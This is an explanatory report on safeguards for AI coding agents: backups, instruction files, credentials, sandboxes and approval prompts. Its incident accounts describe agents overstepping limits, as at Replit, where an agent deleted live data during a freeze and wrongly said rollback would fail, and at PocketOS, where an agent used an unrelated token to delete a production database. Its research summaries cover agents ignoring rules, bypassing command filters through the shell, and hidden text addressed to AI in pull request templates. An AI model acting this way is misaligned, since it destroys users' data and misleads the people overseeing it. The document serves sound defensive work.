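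### What a commit can't bring back

A commit protects the files that Git has copied and nothing else. It doesn't cover:

- **Unsaved edits.** Git reads files from the disk, so text that exists only in an open editor window isn't in the commit.
- **Ignored files.** Teams tell Git to leave out passwords and large data files. If old_orders.csv is on that list, no commit contains it.
- **Databases.** The repository holds the code that reads the shop's orders, but the orders themselves are in a database.
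- **The history itself.** An agent that can run Git can also rewrite the commits or delete the hidden folder that holds them. A copy on another server helps only if the agent can't overwrite that as well.
- **Deployed infrastructure.** Restoring an old configuration file doesn't rebuild a deleted server, and a rebuilt server starts without its data.
- **Messages already sent.** An email to every customer stays in their inboxes.

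People can sometimes make up for an action they can't undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls such actions compensatable and gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. It classes deleting account archives and completing a financial settlement as irreversible, and proposes an undo screen that marks such steps so that users don't expect to get everything back. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back, and even fewer could undo effects on outside systems.

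### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, lost the course platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in his newsletter alexeyondata, and later gave more details in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Rootly.

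The platform ran on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and Grigorev managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on the list. Claude Code had advised Grigorev to keep his two projects separate, but he was adding a second website to the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

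At about 10 p.m., Grigorev began deploying the changes from a new laptop. Claude Code ran Terraform for him in a mode that skips permission requests. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating all of it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent, but it had already created some duplicates. He told it to delete only those. He told Rootly that he also instructed the agent not to touch production and to show him the list first.

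While the agent was cleaning up, Grigorev fetched an archive containing the real state file from his old computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file, so Terraform's list now contained the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. That sounded logical to him, so he let the agent run it. The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the production system.

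Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night. But the automated backups had disappeared along with the database. Around midnight, he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill, and support replied in about 40 minutes. AWS still had a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account, and used it to restore the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, about 24 hours after the deletion. He wrote that without the snapshot, the data from older courses would have been permanently lost.

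He then changed how he worked:

- Agents no longer run Terraform commands. He reviews every plan and runs any destructive command himself.
- The state file is in S3, Amazon's file storage, instead of on one laptop.
- Both Terraform and AWS now have deletion protection switched on for the database.
- Extra backups go to S3, outside Terraform's control, and S3 keeps earlier versions of them.
- Every night, a script builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it works.

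He also moved the new website into a separate Terraform project, though it stayed in the same AWS account.

### Why a backup needs its own storage and credentials

Grigorev's nightly backups didn't protect his data because one action could delete both the database and its copies. His new backups in S3 would survive another `terraform destroy`, but they are still in the same AWS account. An agent with full administrator rights to that account could delete the database, the new backups and their earlier versions.

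It would be safer to keep the copies in a separate account and never give the agent a credential for it. The backup program can be allowed to add new copies but not to delete old ones. Grigorev told Rootly that he would use separate accounts for development and production if he had a team for each service, but working alone, he didn't want the extra work. That choice is reasonable for a small course site but much harder to defend for a company that holds other people's medical or financial records.

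His nightly test addresses another weakness. He had relied on backups without ever trying the whole recovery process. Even a tested backup can't restore anything people entered after the last copy.

### Cheaper mistakes, but not fewer

Commits, checkpoints and backups make an agent's mistakes easier to recover from, but not less frequent. Some of Grigorev's other changes can also help prevent mistakes, though they are still ways of accommodating the agent. He moved the state file, which removed the condition that led to the original problem, and he runs destructive commands himself, which gives him a chance to stop the next one.

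Newer models still make the underlying mistakes. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran agents based on five current models through them. The agents repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model. The rate was at most 1% in versions that differed only in lacking the hazard blamed for the incident, such as tests that used the live database. Everyday work contains fewer such hazards, so these figures don't show how often agents fail in practice.

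The ability to undo work may lead developers to take more risks. Osmani finds it much less stressful to try a bold change when he knows he can reverse it. If other developers also give agents riskier tasks for that reason, agents could make more mistakes overall, even if each one does less harm. The extra risk is usually worth taking with code in a repository, but not with a live database unless someone has recently checked that the backup works.

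## Writing rules for agents to follow

Backups limit the damage after an agent deletes something. Developers also try to prevent deletions by giving the agent written rules about what it must not do. But agents breaking rules was the most common complaint in the session logs that Tang and colleagues studied, which raises the question of how much a written rule can achieve.

### Where the text is kept and when the agent reads it

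Developers give agents rules in several ways. At the bicycle shop, they might look like this:

| Kind of rule | Example | Where the text is kept | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | "Run the tests before you commit." | A file in the repository, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, or a personal file on the developer's computer | At the start of every session |
| Task brief | "Change only the orders page and its tests." | The prompt, or a document that the prompt refers to | At the start of that task |
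| Code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system | "Change nothing in the live shop until Monday." | Often just a chat message | When the developer sends it |
| Standing correction | "Write dates with the day before the month." | The chat at first, then the instruction file | In every session, once it is in the file |

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how an instruction file reaches the model. Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md directly after the vendor's system prompt and adds that the model must follow the file exactly as written. Codex inserts AGENTS.md in a similar way, but without the emphatic wording. The model sees the project's code only after the agent uses a tool to read it, so the code counts as tool output. Models learn in training to rank tool output below instructions, so that text planted in a web page or file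 can't redirect them.

A rule in the instruction file strongly influences what the model does, but it doesn't change what the computer allows. Suppose the shop's CLAUDE.md says "Never delete old_orders.csv". The model reads that line along with the request, the code and the results of its commands, which makes it much less likely to produce the command `rm old_orders.csv`. If the model produces the command anyway, nothing checks it against the rule before it runs.

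### How one correction becomes a permanent rule

Suppose the agent writes a date with the month first, and the developer corrects it. Two days later, in a new session without the earlier conversation, the agent makes the same mistake. After the third time, she adds a line about dates to CLAUDE.md. The agent then reads that line in every session, for everyone who works on the repository.

A single correction can sometimes lead to a new rule, and an agent may draft it. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in the repository for .NET, a widely used programming platform. One scheduled agent looks for failing tests, another tries to fix them, and a third reads the maintainers' feedback and proposes changes to the agents' instructions. After a rejected attempt to modify a cryptography test, the third agent proposed a rule that sends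 such cases to the people responsible for that area. The rule went through review and became part of the shared instructions.

Instructions are much easier to add than to remove. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared were removed in mass rewrites, which cut at least three-quarters of a file at once. The files then began growing again.

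Chakrabarti's explanation is that nobody can safely delete a rule without knowing why it is there, and only 0.9% of the instructions included a reason. A year later, a colleague who finds the line about dates can't tell whether current models still need it. In a simulation, AI maintainers that noted the reason for each instruction ended up with 1.4% more instructions than a reference set, compared with 211.3% more for those that didn't. The two groups' prompts worked equally well.

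Instruction files also accumulate prohibitions. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) counted 685 additions of headings for dos and don'ts, against 145 deletions. But an earlier study, cited in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), found that most instruction files for the Cursor editor did not change after they were introduced.

An outdated instruction file can do harm because agents keep following it. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex changed working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the code no longer passed the project's original tests.

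### The Replit deletion of July 2025

The best-known failure of a written rule happened on Replit, a service for building apps in the browser. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's agent and posting about it on social media. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

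According to Fortune, the agent nevertheless deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies from the live database. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had run unauthorised commands and panicked when its queries came back empty. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and, Tom's Hardware reported, rated the damage at 95 out of 100. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, so its claim that it panicked is poor evidence of why it ran the commands.

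The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack quoted Replit's documentation, which said that rollbacks included "any database changes". SaaStr, Lemkin's own site, later wrote that the agent had lacked access to the documentation on backups and rollbacks. The agent may have been guessing.

Repeating the rules didn't make the agent follow them. The Register reported, in an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that Lemkin saw the agent violate the freeze again seconds after one of his posts. The agent had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people, although Lemkin said he had told it "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this."

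Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it "unacceptable" and announced changes within days. The most important was separating development and production databases. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, new apps start with a clean production database. Changes go to the development database, and developers must move them into production themselves. Replit also improved its rollback system and began building a planning mode where users can discuss a project with the agent without risking their code.

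Separating the databases is accommodation, because the model may make changes during a freeze again, but its mistakes in development should no longer reach the live data. Lemkin told Fortune that even if he had known what he has since learned, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged what the agent told him about the database.

### Limits that exist only as text

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic test. The researchers used agents to translate a particle physics program from Fortran to C++. An author agent wrote code and a reviewer agent checked it. The author agent was allowed a limited number of rounds of model calls before handing over to the reviewer. In eight runs, the researchers' own program, CodeScribe, enforced the limit. In three others, Claude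 Code ran the same kind of loop, but the limit was only in the prompt.

Claude Code's author agents often exceeded the limit, and one reached 67 rounds against a limit of 30. No CodeScribe agent went over, because the program enforced the limit. With the model Opus 5, the Claude Code loops still translated 15 and 13 files, about as many as CodeScribe's 12 to 15. They cost $17.76 and $24.50, compared with $12.87 to $15.69 for CodeScribe. The systems also differed in other ways, such as which commands they allowed, so the overruns may explain only part of the extra cost.

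Abdo and Brom cite this result in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) and report a similar weakness in their own projects. They instructed Claude Code to check for undeclared file changes after each block of tasks and to stop if it found any. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped only four times. Most of the changes came from their own requests or from outside programs such as a cloud-sync client, so carrying on was often reasonable, but the agent was deciding for itself when the rule applied. The helper agents that carried out the tasks did better. Their instructions limited them to a list of files, and they left only one undeclared change in the project's output folder.

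### How well agents follow instruction files

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) turned instructions from 268 repositories into small scripts that checked whether agents' commits complied. Where the researchers could measure compliance, agents followed the instructions more often than not, but compliance varied by agent and by kind of instruction.

Agents tended to follow an instruction either consistently or not at all. This split may come partly from small samples, since about a quarter of the instructions applied to a single commit and so could only score 0% or 100%. The scripts also couldn't check instructions such as "run the linter", which leave no trace in the finished files.

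The wording of a rule can make a large difference to whether an agent follows it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files for 86 tasks, requiring the agent to put a certain comment in every Python function it added or changed. When the rule was a direct instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 complied fully in 71.6% of sessions. When it began with "Never", the rate fell to 17.3%. The more capable Opus 5 varied less, from 64.2% to 78.0% across four wordings, while two open-weight models stayed below 21% with every wording. The researchers tried only one sentence in each style, so this doesn't prove that prohibitions work badly in general.

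Agents can follow most rules and still break at least one in most tasks. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 358 tasks with an average of about eight constraints each. The best system met 70.1% of the constraints, but met all of them in only 19.0% of the tasks. A developer with 39 instructions in her file can expect the agent to miss some of them.

### Rules for other people's agents

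Open-source projects receive code from strangers, who increasingly use agents to write it. Maintainers can reject a pull request, but they can't set permissions on a stranger's computer, so they write rules and hope the agent follows them.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on such rules. Without a reminder, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. They sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but never rules that required them to refuse the work or hand it to a person. When the researchers quoted the ban in the prompt, three of the four agents still never refused, and GPT-5.5 refused in at most 10% of runs.

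Some maintainers put their rules where an agent is more likely to see them. Projects often supply a template for pull request descriptions, which a contributor's agent may fill in. The template can contain comments that GitHub doesn't display on the page but an agent receives with the rest of the text. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI. They classed 345 cases as defensive, 309 of them in pull requests.

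They broke down the requests for 313 of these cases, all from June to September 2026:

- **Leave the human's part alone (56%).** OpenHands, a project that builds coding agents, tells them not to edit the "HUMAN section" of its template, so that a person vouches for the testing.
- **Identify yourself (about 32%).** A project called Fleet asks agents to add the name of their tool and model.
- **Reveal yourself through a trap (4%).** One project asks automated agents to add three robot emojis to the title, where the maintainers will see them.

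The remaining cases set other limits on what an agent could change or submit. The practice is uncommon, since OpenHands, PostHog and Vexa wrote 69% of these texts. The count probably understates how many pull requests carry them, because the researchers excluded items whose hidden text came entirely from a template. They didn't measure how often agents comply, but they mention one pull request at Fleet in which the agent did identify itself.

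### What written rules are good for

Written rules take almost no effort to add, and developers can use them to explain intentions that they can't express by blocking changes to a file with permissions, such as that the accountant still needs the file or that they prefer a small change to a tidy one.

Some evidence suggests that written rules help. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot study by Qu and colleagues, who ran Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 on 76 pairs of tasks. When the prompt ended with a statement of what the agent was and wasn't allowed to do, the agent never acted outside the request. Without that statement, it went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs. Xu and Wu also reduced the problem with outdated files by adding one sentence, in which they told agents to follow the existing code when it differed from the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that matched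 the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the share of runs that passed their tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

It is less clear whether instruction files make agents faster or more capable. Voria and colleagues cite a study that associated AGENTS.md files with a 28.6% shorter running time. But *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that instruction files increased costs and the number of steps, without significantly changing how many tasks agents completed. The agents generally followed the instructions and did more testing. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) offers a reason they didn't complete more tasks: agents failed real tasks because they couldn't write the right code, not because they lacked information about the repository.

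Written rules are therefore most useful for getting an agent to work the way a developer wants, when an occasional lapse does little harm. If the agent sometimes ignores the rule about dates, the developer loses a minute fixing them. A rule against deleting the shop's customer database is worth writing too, but a single lapse could destroy the database, so the developer also needs a restriction that holds when the agent ignores the rule.

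## Restricting repositories, credentials and commands

If the shop's agent has no credential for the customer database, it can't delete the database even if it ignores the rule against doing so. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) distinguishes written rules from enforced limits. It calls an instruction in a project file a preference, a permission rule a control, and a sandbox a boundary that the operating system enforces. Organisations can also set a managed policy, the only one of the four that users can't switch off themselves.

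### What each limit stops

The developer at the bicycle shop could use any of these limits, or several together:

| Limit | What the system checks | What it refuses | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Whether an operation changes anything | Edits and deletions | Reading a password and sending it elsewhere |
| List of allowed commands | The text of each command | Commands that match nothing on the list | Harm from an allowed command, such as a test script that deletes files |
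| Sandbox | Which files and network addresses a program uses | Anything outside the boundary | Damage to files inside the boundary |
| Narrow, short-lived credential | What the key permits and whether it has expired | Requests beyond its scope or after its expiry | Harmful requests within its scope, and any broader key the agent finds |
| Separate test and production systems | Which system a credential belongs to | Test credentials on the production system | Anything the agent does with a production credential |
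| Protected branch | Whether a change meets the conditions for that branch | Direct changes, or merges without the required review and checks | Bad code that passes, and damage outside the repository |

Where a check runs affects whether the agent can alter it. The agent product usually checks commands and file edits, the operating system enforces a sandbox, and a remote service such as GitHub checks credentials and protected branches. An agent on the developer's laptop can't alter a check on GitHub's servers unless its credential lets it change the settings. An agent with an administrator's key can switch off branch protection, so the shop's agent should have an ordinary contributor's key.

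According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code is read-only by default and needs the user's approval to edit files or run commands. Read-only access prevents damage to files but not leaks. In July 2026, a researcher found that the coding assistant Grok Build was uploading entire repositories to its maker's cloud storage, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The company said it would delete the data, but developers whose repositories contained keys or database passwords might still have to replace them. It is safer to keep credentials out of any folder an agent can read.

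### Why blocking a command doesn't block its effect

Shell commands are as much of a problem for access limits as for checkpoints. A product can check every file its built-in tools open, but other programs carry out shell commands, so many products compare the command's text with a list of patterns.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. In 77 of the reports, agents could use the shell to get around restrictions on their built-in tools. For example, when a product's file reader blocked access to a file, the agent could still print the contents with the command `cat`.

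Filters on the text of commands were inadequate in 52 reports. A developer who blocks `rm` would also have to block `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other ways to delete a file. A list of allowed commands is stricter because it blocks everything not on the list, but the same command can have very different effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

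These counts don't show how often the limits fail, because people rarely report a filter that worked. Some of the reports also describe weaknesses that hadn't yet harmed anyone. But the method is inherently weak, because a filter that checks only the command can't determine what the command will do.

A sandbox avoids this problem because the operating system checks which files a program touches, whatever command started it. When Zhong and colleagues compared six products, Codex and Cursor turned a sandbox on by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot in VS Code left users to turn it on, and OpenCode had none. In 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where a sandbox could have helped. A sandbox protects much less inside the folder, since the agent needs permission to change files there.

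The researchers also built YoloFS, a file system that applies rules to files instead of commands. It holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and it can prompt the user before a program reads something sensitive. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but they needed less input from the user with it. YoloFS only covers files, so it can't undo a request the agent has sent to another company's server.

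### How PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, it kept its data on Railway, a cloud hosting service. Its founder, Crane, described the loss of its production data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X on 25 April.

The previous afternoon, the company had been using Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes. By Crane's account, the deletion went like this:

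1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
2. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program send instructions to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway a single request with the token, calling a function named `volumeDelete`.
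4. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. This removed the production database and its backups.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane wrote that both Cursor's built-in instructions and the project's own rules should have prevented it. When he asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That reply, like the explanation from Replit's agent, is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

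The latest backup Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. The deletion had also made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

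The companies involved responded differently:

- **Railway** changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours and users can undo them until then. Its dashboard already worked this way. It now delays the deletion of backups too, and it promised to make clearer what each type of token permits. In the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, Railway confirmed the two-day delay, while users asked for narrower tokens.
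- **PocketOS** restored its old backup while it waited, and contacted lawyers. Crane advised other Railway customers to check what their tokens permit, but his post doesn't mention any change to how PocketOS stores its own.
- **Cursor and Anthropic** hadn't said publicly that they were changing anything, as far as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) could tell shortly after the recovery.

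### Who was at fault

Crane blamed Cursor for marketing safeguards that failed, and Railway for letting one request destroy a production database. He wanted every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

Two commentaries on the incident disagree. O'Reilly's *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database* argues that APIs exist for automation, so customers who want a person to confirm an action have to build that step themselves. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* adds that a hosting company can reasonably treat a request with a valid key as intentional. Railway's 48-hour delay largely settles this disagreement, because automated scripts can still delete things without a person present and the owner has two days to notice a mistake.

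Crane also wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or project, but the token in this case covered the whole account. He conceded that Railway hadn't made the right choice obvious. The Daily WTF's writer tried creating a project token and found that it could still do anything within a single environment. Crane therefore overstated his case, since PocketOS could have used a narrower token, but any token that could change production domains could also have deleted production data.

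The Daily WTF puts more of the blame on PocketOS, for leaving a powerful key where an agent could find it and for relying on Railway for both hosting and backups. That criticism is fair, but the site's suggestion that the team had turned off Cursor's protections is less certain, because Crane's post doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands.

O'Reilly's article focuses on the token, which had broad permissions, was stored on disk and never expired. If PocketOS had created a new token for each job, the agent would have had to ask a person for one, and that person might have noticed what it was about to do. But giving the agent a narrower token wouldn't have been enough, because it went looking for one with more access. The writer says the same thing had recently happened to a client. A developer therefore has to consider every credential the agent can read, including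 those she never meant it to use. A sandbox that hid the file with the domain token would have stopped this deletion at the second step.

PocketOS had separated staging from production, as Replit did after its agent deleted live data, but the separation failed because the same token worked in both.

Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through its own server for AI tools, which uses tokens that expire quickly and lets the customer choose which projects the agent can reach. Crane had criticised this server before the data came back, because he believed it relied on the same all-powerful tokens. An agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use, and the server does not restrict other tokens on the customer's computer. Abdelwahab therefore overstated the protection when he wrote that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

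Better access controls would have prevented the loss, but the agent still tried to solve a minor problem in a test system by deleting something it hadn't been asked to delete. Railway's changes accommodate such mistakes, because they make the deletion recoverable but no less likely.

### How many developers restrict their agents

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of respondents restricted agent access, and 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions. The 53% is only a rough guide to what developers in general do, because respondents reported their own habits and the researchers recruited them through social media and the survey platform Prolific without aiming for a representative sample.

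Developers who gave their agents more freedom showed no general tendency to compensate with more safeguards. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and tested 110 combinations of a development activity and a safeguard. They found no significant link between greater autonomy and use of the safeguard in any of them. Developers who worried more about security weren't significantly more likely to use safeguards either. The survey was small, so it could have missed weak links.

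Public repositories provide more direct evidence. Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026), in *GHAgentCI*, searched almost 197,000 active repositories for agents in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs called workflows, and found that 6,345 had used one. For example, a comment on a bug report might start an agent that reads the discussion and suggests a label or a fix.

Among agent workflows triggered by issues or comments, 85% limited who could start them, which stops strangers from running the project's agent. But only 19% explicitly declared permissions for the token that GitHub gives each job. In the rest, the token gets the repository's default permissions. These may be read-only, but somebody could later widen them for another reason and unknowingly give the agent more access.

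The researchers found 327 workflows with a trigger that can expose a project's secrets when a stranger opens a pull request, and only 55% of these limited who could start them. About half of the 1,120 workflow definitions they examined in GitHub's own format for agents set custom rules for network access, but only 2.7% explicitly configured a sandbox. These figures come from the files that define the workflows, so they don't show what the agents did.

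### Open-source projects that restrict agents

Limiting who can start a project's own agent doesn't stop strangers from submitting code that their own agents wrote. Some projects forbid such contributions. The council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, voted in April 2024 to ban content made with the help of AI tools. But a pull request doesn't reliably show how somebody wrote the code, so such a ban depends largely on contributors being honest. It also depends on their agents following the policy, which agents seldom did in the tests of contribution rules.

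In January 2026, the maintainers of the drawing software tldraw announced that they would automatically close pull requests from outside contributors, after receiving more and more that were entirely AI-generated. This works even if nobody can tell which pull requests an agent wrote, but it also turns away people who wrote their code by hand.

Other projects have stopped running agents of their own. Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 20% of repositories with agent workflows no longer had any after three months, and 44% after a year. The infrastructure company Pulumi removed Copilot setup files from 33 repositories together, and 32 repositories for packages in the programming language R all stopped using agents on 13 September 2026. The data don't include the reasons. Some projects may have moved their agents to shared workflows elsewhere, which the researchers' tool could miss.

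### Why developers loosen the limits

Limits also interfere with legitimate work. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, sandboxes had blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Many products then offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox. The researchers say that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off altogether.

One Cursor user turned off file-deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Letting the agent act without asking for approval was a contributing cause in 80 of the 290 reports.

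These cases show that developers loosen limits and sometimes regret it, but not how common this is, since people who do so without trouble have nothing to report. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in ordinary use, new users of Claude Code automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions. The figure comes from the Anthropic study that found experienced users approving fewer steps individually. Experienced users may have loosened approvals because they trusted the agent, not because its limits were slowing them down. Skipping approvals also doesn't necessarily remove other restrictions, such as a sandbox.

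Some products make it hard to loosen a limit only slightly or to restore it later. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Codex could have an AI review actions instead of asking the user, but only for every tool in the session or for none. In Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents, users couldn't withdraw access to a folder after granting it.

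Developers want finer controls. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy, about a third of the answers mentioned firmer limits, such as permissions and protection for sensitive data. One respondent wanted to decide "exactly what the agent can access, modify, delete, or deploy" without supervising every action.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose developers, after trying it out, let agents edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. Agents still need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because some files there control agents' permissions, and an agent that could edit them might widen its own. The user also has to confirm every computing job before the agent submits it.

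## Asking a person to approve each risky action

Developers set access limits before an agent starts work, so they can't base those limits on the agent's reason for running a particular command. A permission prompt lets them decide whether to allow the command when the agent tries to run it.

### What triggers a prompt and what an answer allows

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file edit and shell command, but Codex asks less often because its agent works in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent needs approval only to cross the sandbox boundary, for example to reach the internet.

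If the bicycle shop's agent proposes running `python3 cleanup.py` to tidy up some data files, the developer will probably see little more than that line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed the designs in use and found that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. Prompts for file edits can be more informative because they can show the lines that will change.

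If the developer allows a command once, it runs, and the next command triggers another prompt. She can also tell the product to stop asking about commands that match a rule, either for the session or permanently. A narrow rule might cover only the project's test command, while a rule for everything that starts with `python3` lets the agent run any Python program, including one it just wrote.

Refusing a command stops only that command, and the agent may try another way to get the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that products let users say whether they are refusing a single action or the whole approach.

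### Approving an action is not the same as reviewing code

To approve an action, a developer has to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of other work. In code review, by contrast, she reads changes that already exist and can go back to them. Some of a command's effects never show up in the code, so the approval prompt may be her only chance to catch them.

A person asked to approve a command may not be able to tell from its text what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard pair of commands whose effects depend on a file in the project called the Makefile. The user would see the same approval prompt in a project where `make clean` deletes only the `build` folder as in one where it deletes the source code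 and the repository's history.

Uninformative prompts like this contributed to the problem in 31 of the 290 file misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. A careful developer could open the Makefile before answering, but then she would have to do part of the agent's work at every prompt.

### The North Carolina State survey

In a survey led from North Carolina State University, Wu and colleagues asked developers both how carefully they reviewed code and how carefully they approved actions. The researchers recruited people over five weeks, first through personal referrals and social media posts, mainly on LinkedIn. These mostly reached North Americans, so they then used Prolific to find people elsewhere. They paid $6 for each valid response.

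The researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203. Basic checks removed 122, including incomplete and duplicate submissions and five from self-identified bots or language models. The researchers then dropped 251 responses from the social media channel because people had finished a 20–30 minute survey in under 13 minutes. Finally, they inspected 38 suspicious responses by hand and excluded seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". Of the 203 people left, 124 came through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific. About 64% lived in the United States, and 79% used Claude Code.

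The survey covered seven types of action, such as installing software, running destructive commands and changing production settings. The share of respondents who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and outside services.

| Group | Share who often approved at least one type of action without close review |
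|---|---|
| All respondents | 64% |
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 61% |
| Reviewed code less carefully | 67% |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents | 70% |
| Knew of none | 43% |

The gap between 61% and 67% could be due to chance, so developers who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving actions. But developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files.

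Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to check the agents' requests for approval less closely. Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy people allowed in 11 kinds of work with how they handled approvals for the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, people who allowed more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited agents' actions, so most of the others have no routine way to discover a bad approval later unless its effects appear in the code.

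### Why the survey can't show what causes careless approval

Surprisingly, people who knew about incidents approved more actions without close review. Someone who uses agents all day may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Careless approval could also have led to some of the incidents people knew about. The result therefore doesn't show that learning about incidents makes developers careless.

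Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and for how they were recruited. People who knew of incidents still had 2.76 times the odds of frequently approving actions without close review, with a margin of error from 1.32 to 5.78. That makes heavy use a less likely explanation, but other differences, such as workload or type of task, could matter.

The survey's question about approval also has limits. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without studying it can be sensible. The survey didn't ask which commands people had approved in advance, so a developer who was prompted only for risky commands could give the same answer as one who was prompted for every command.

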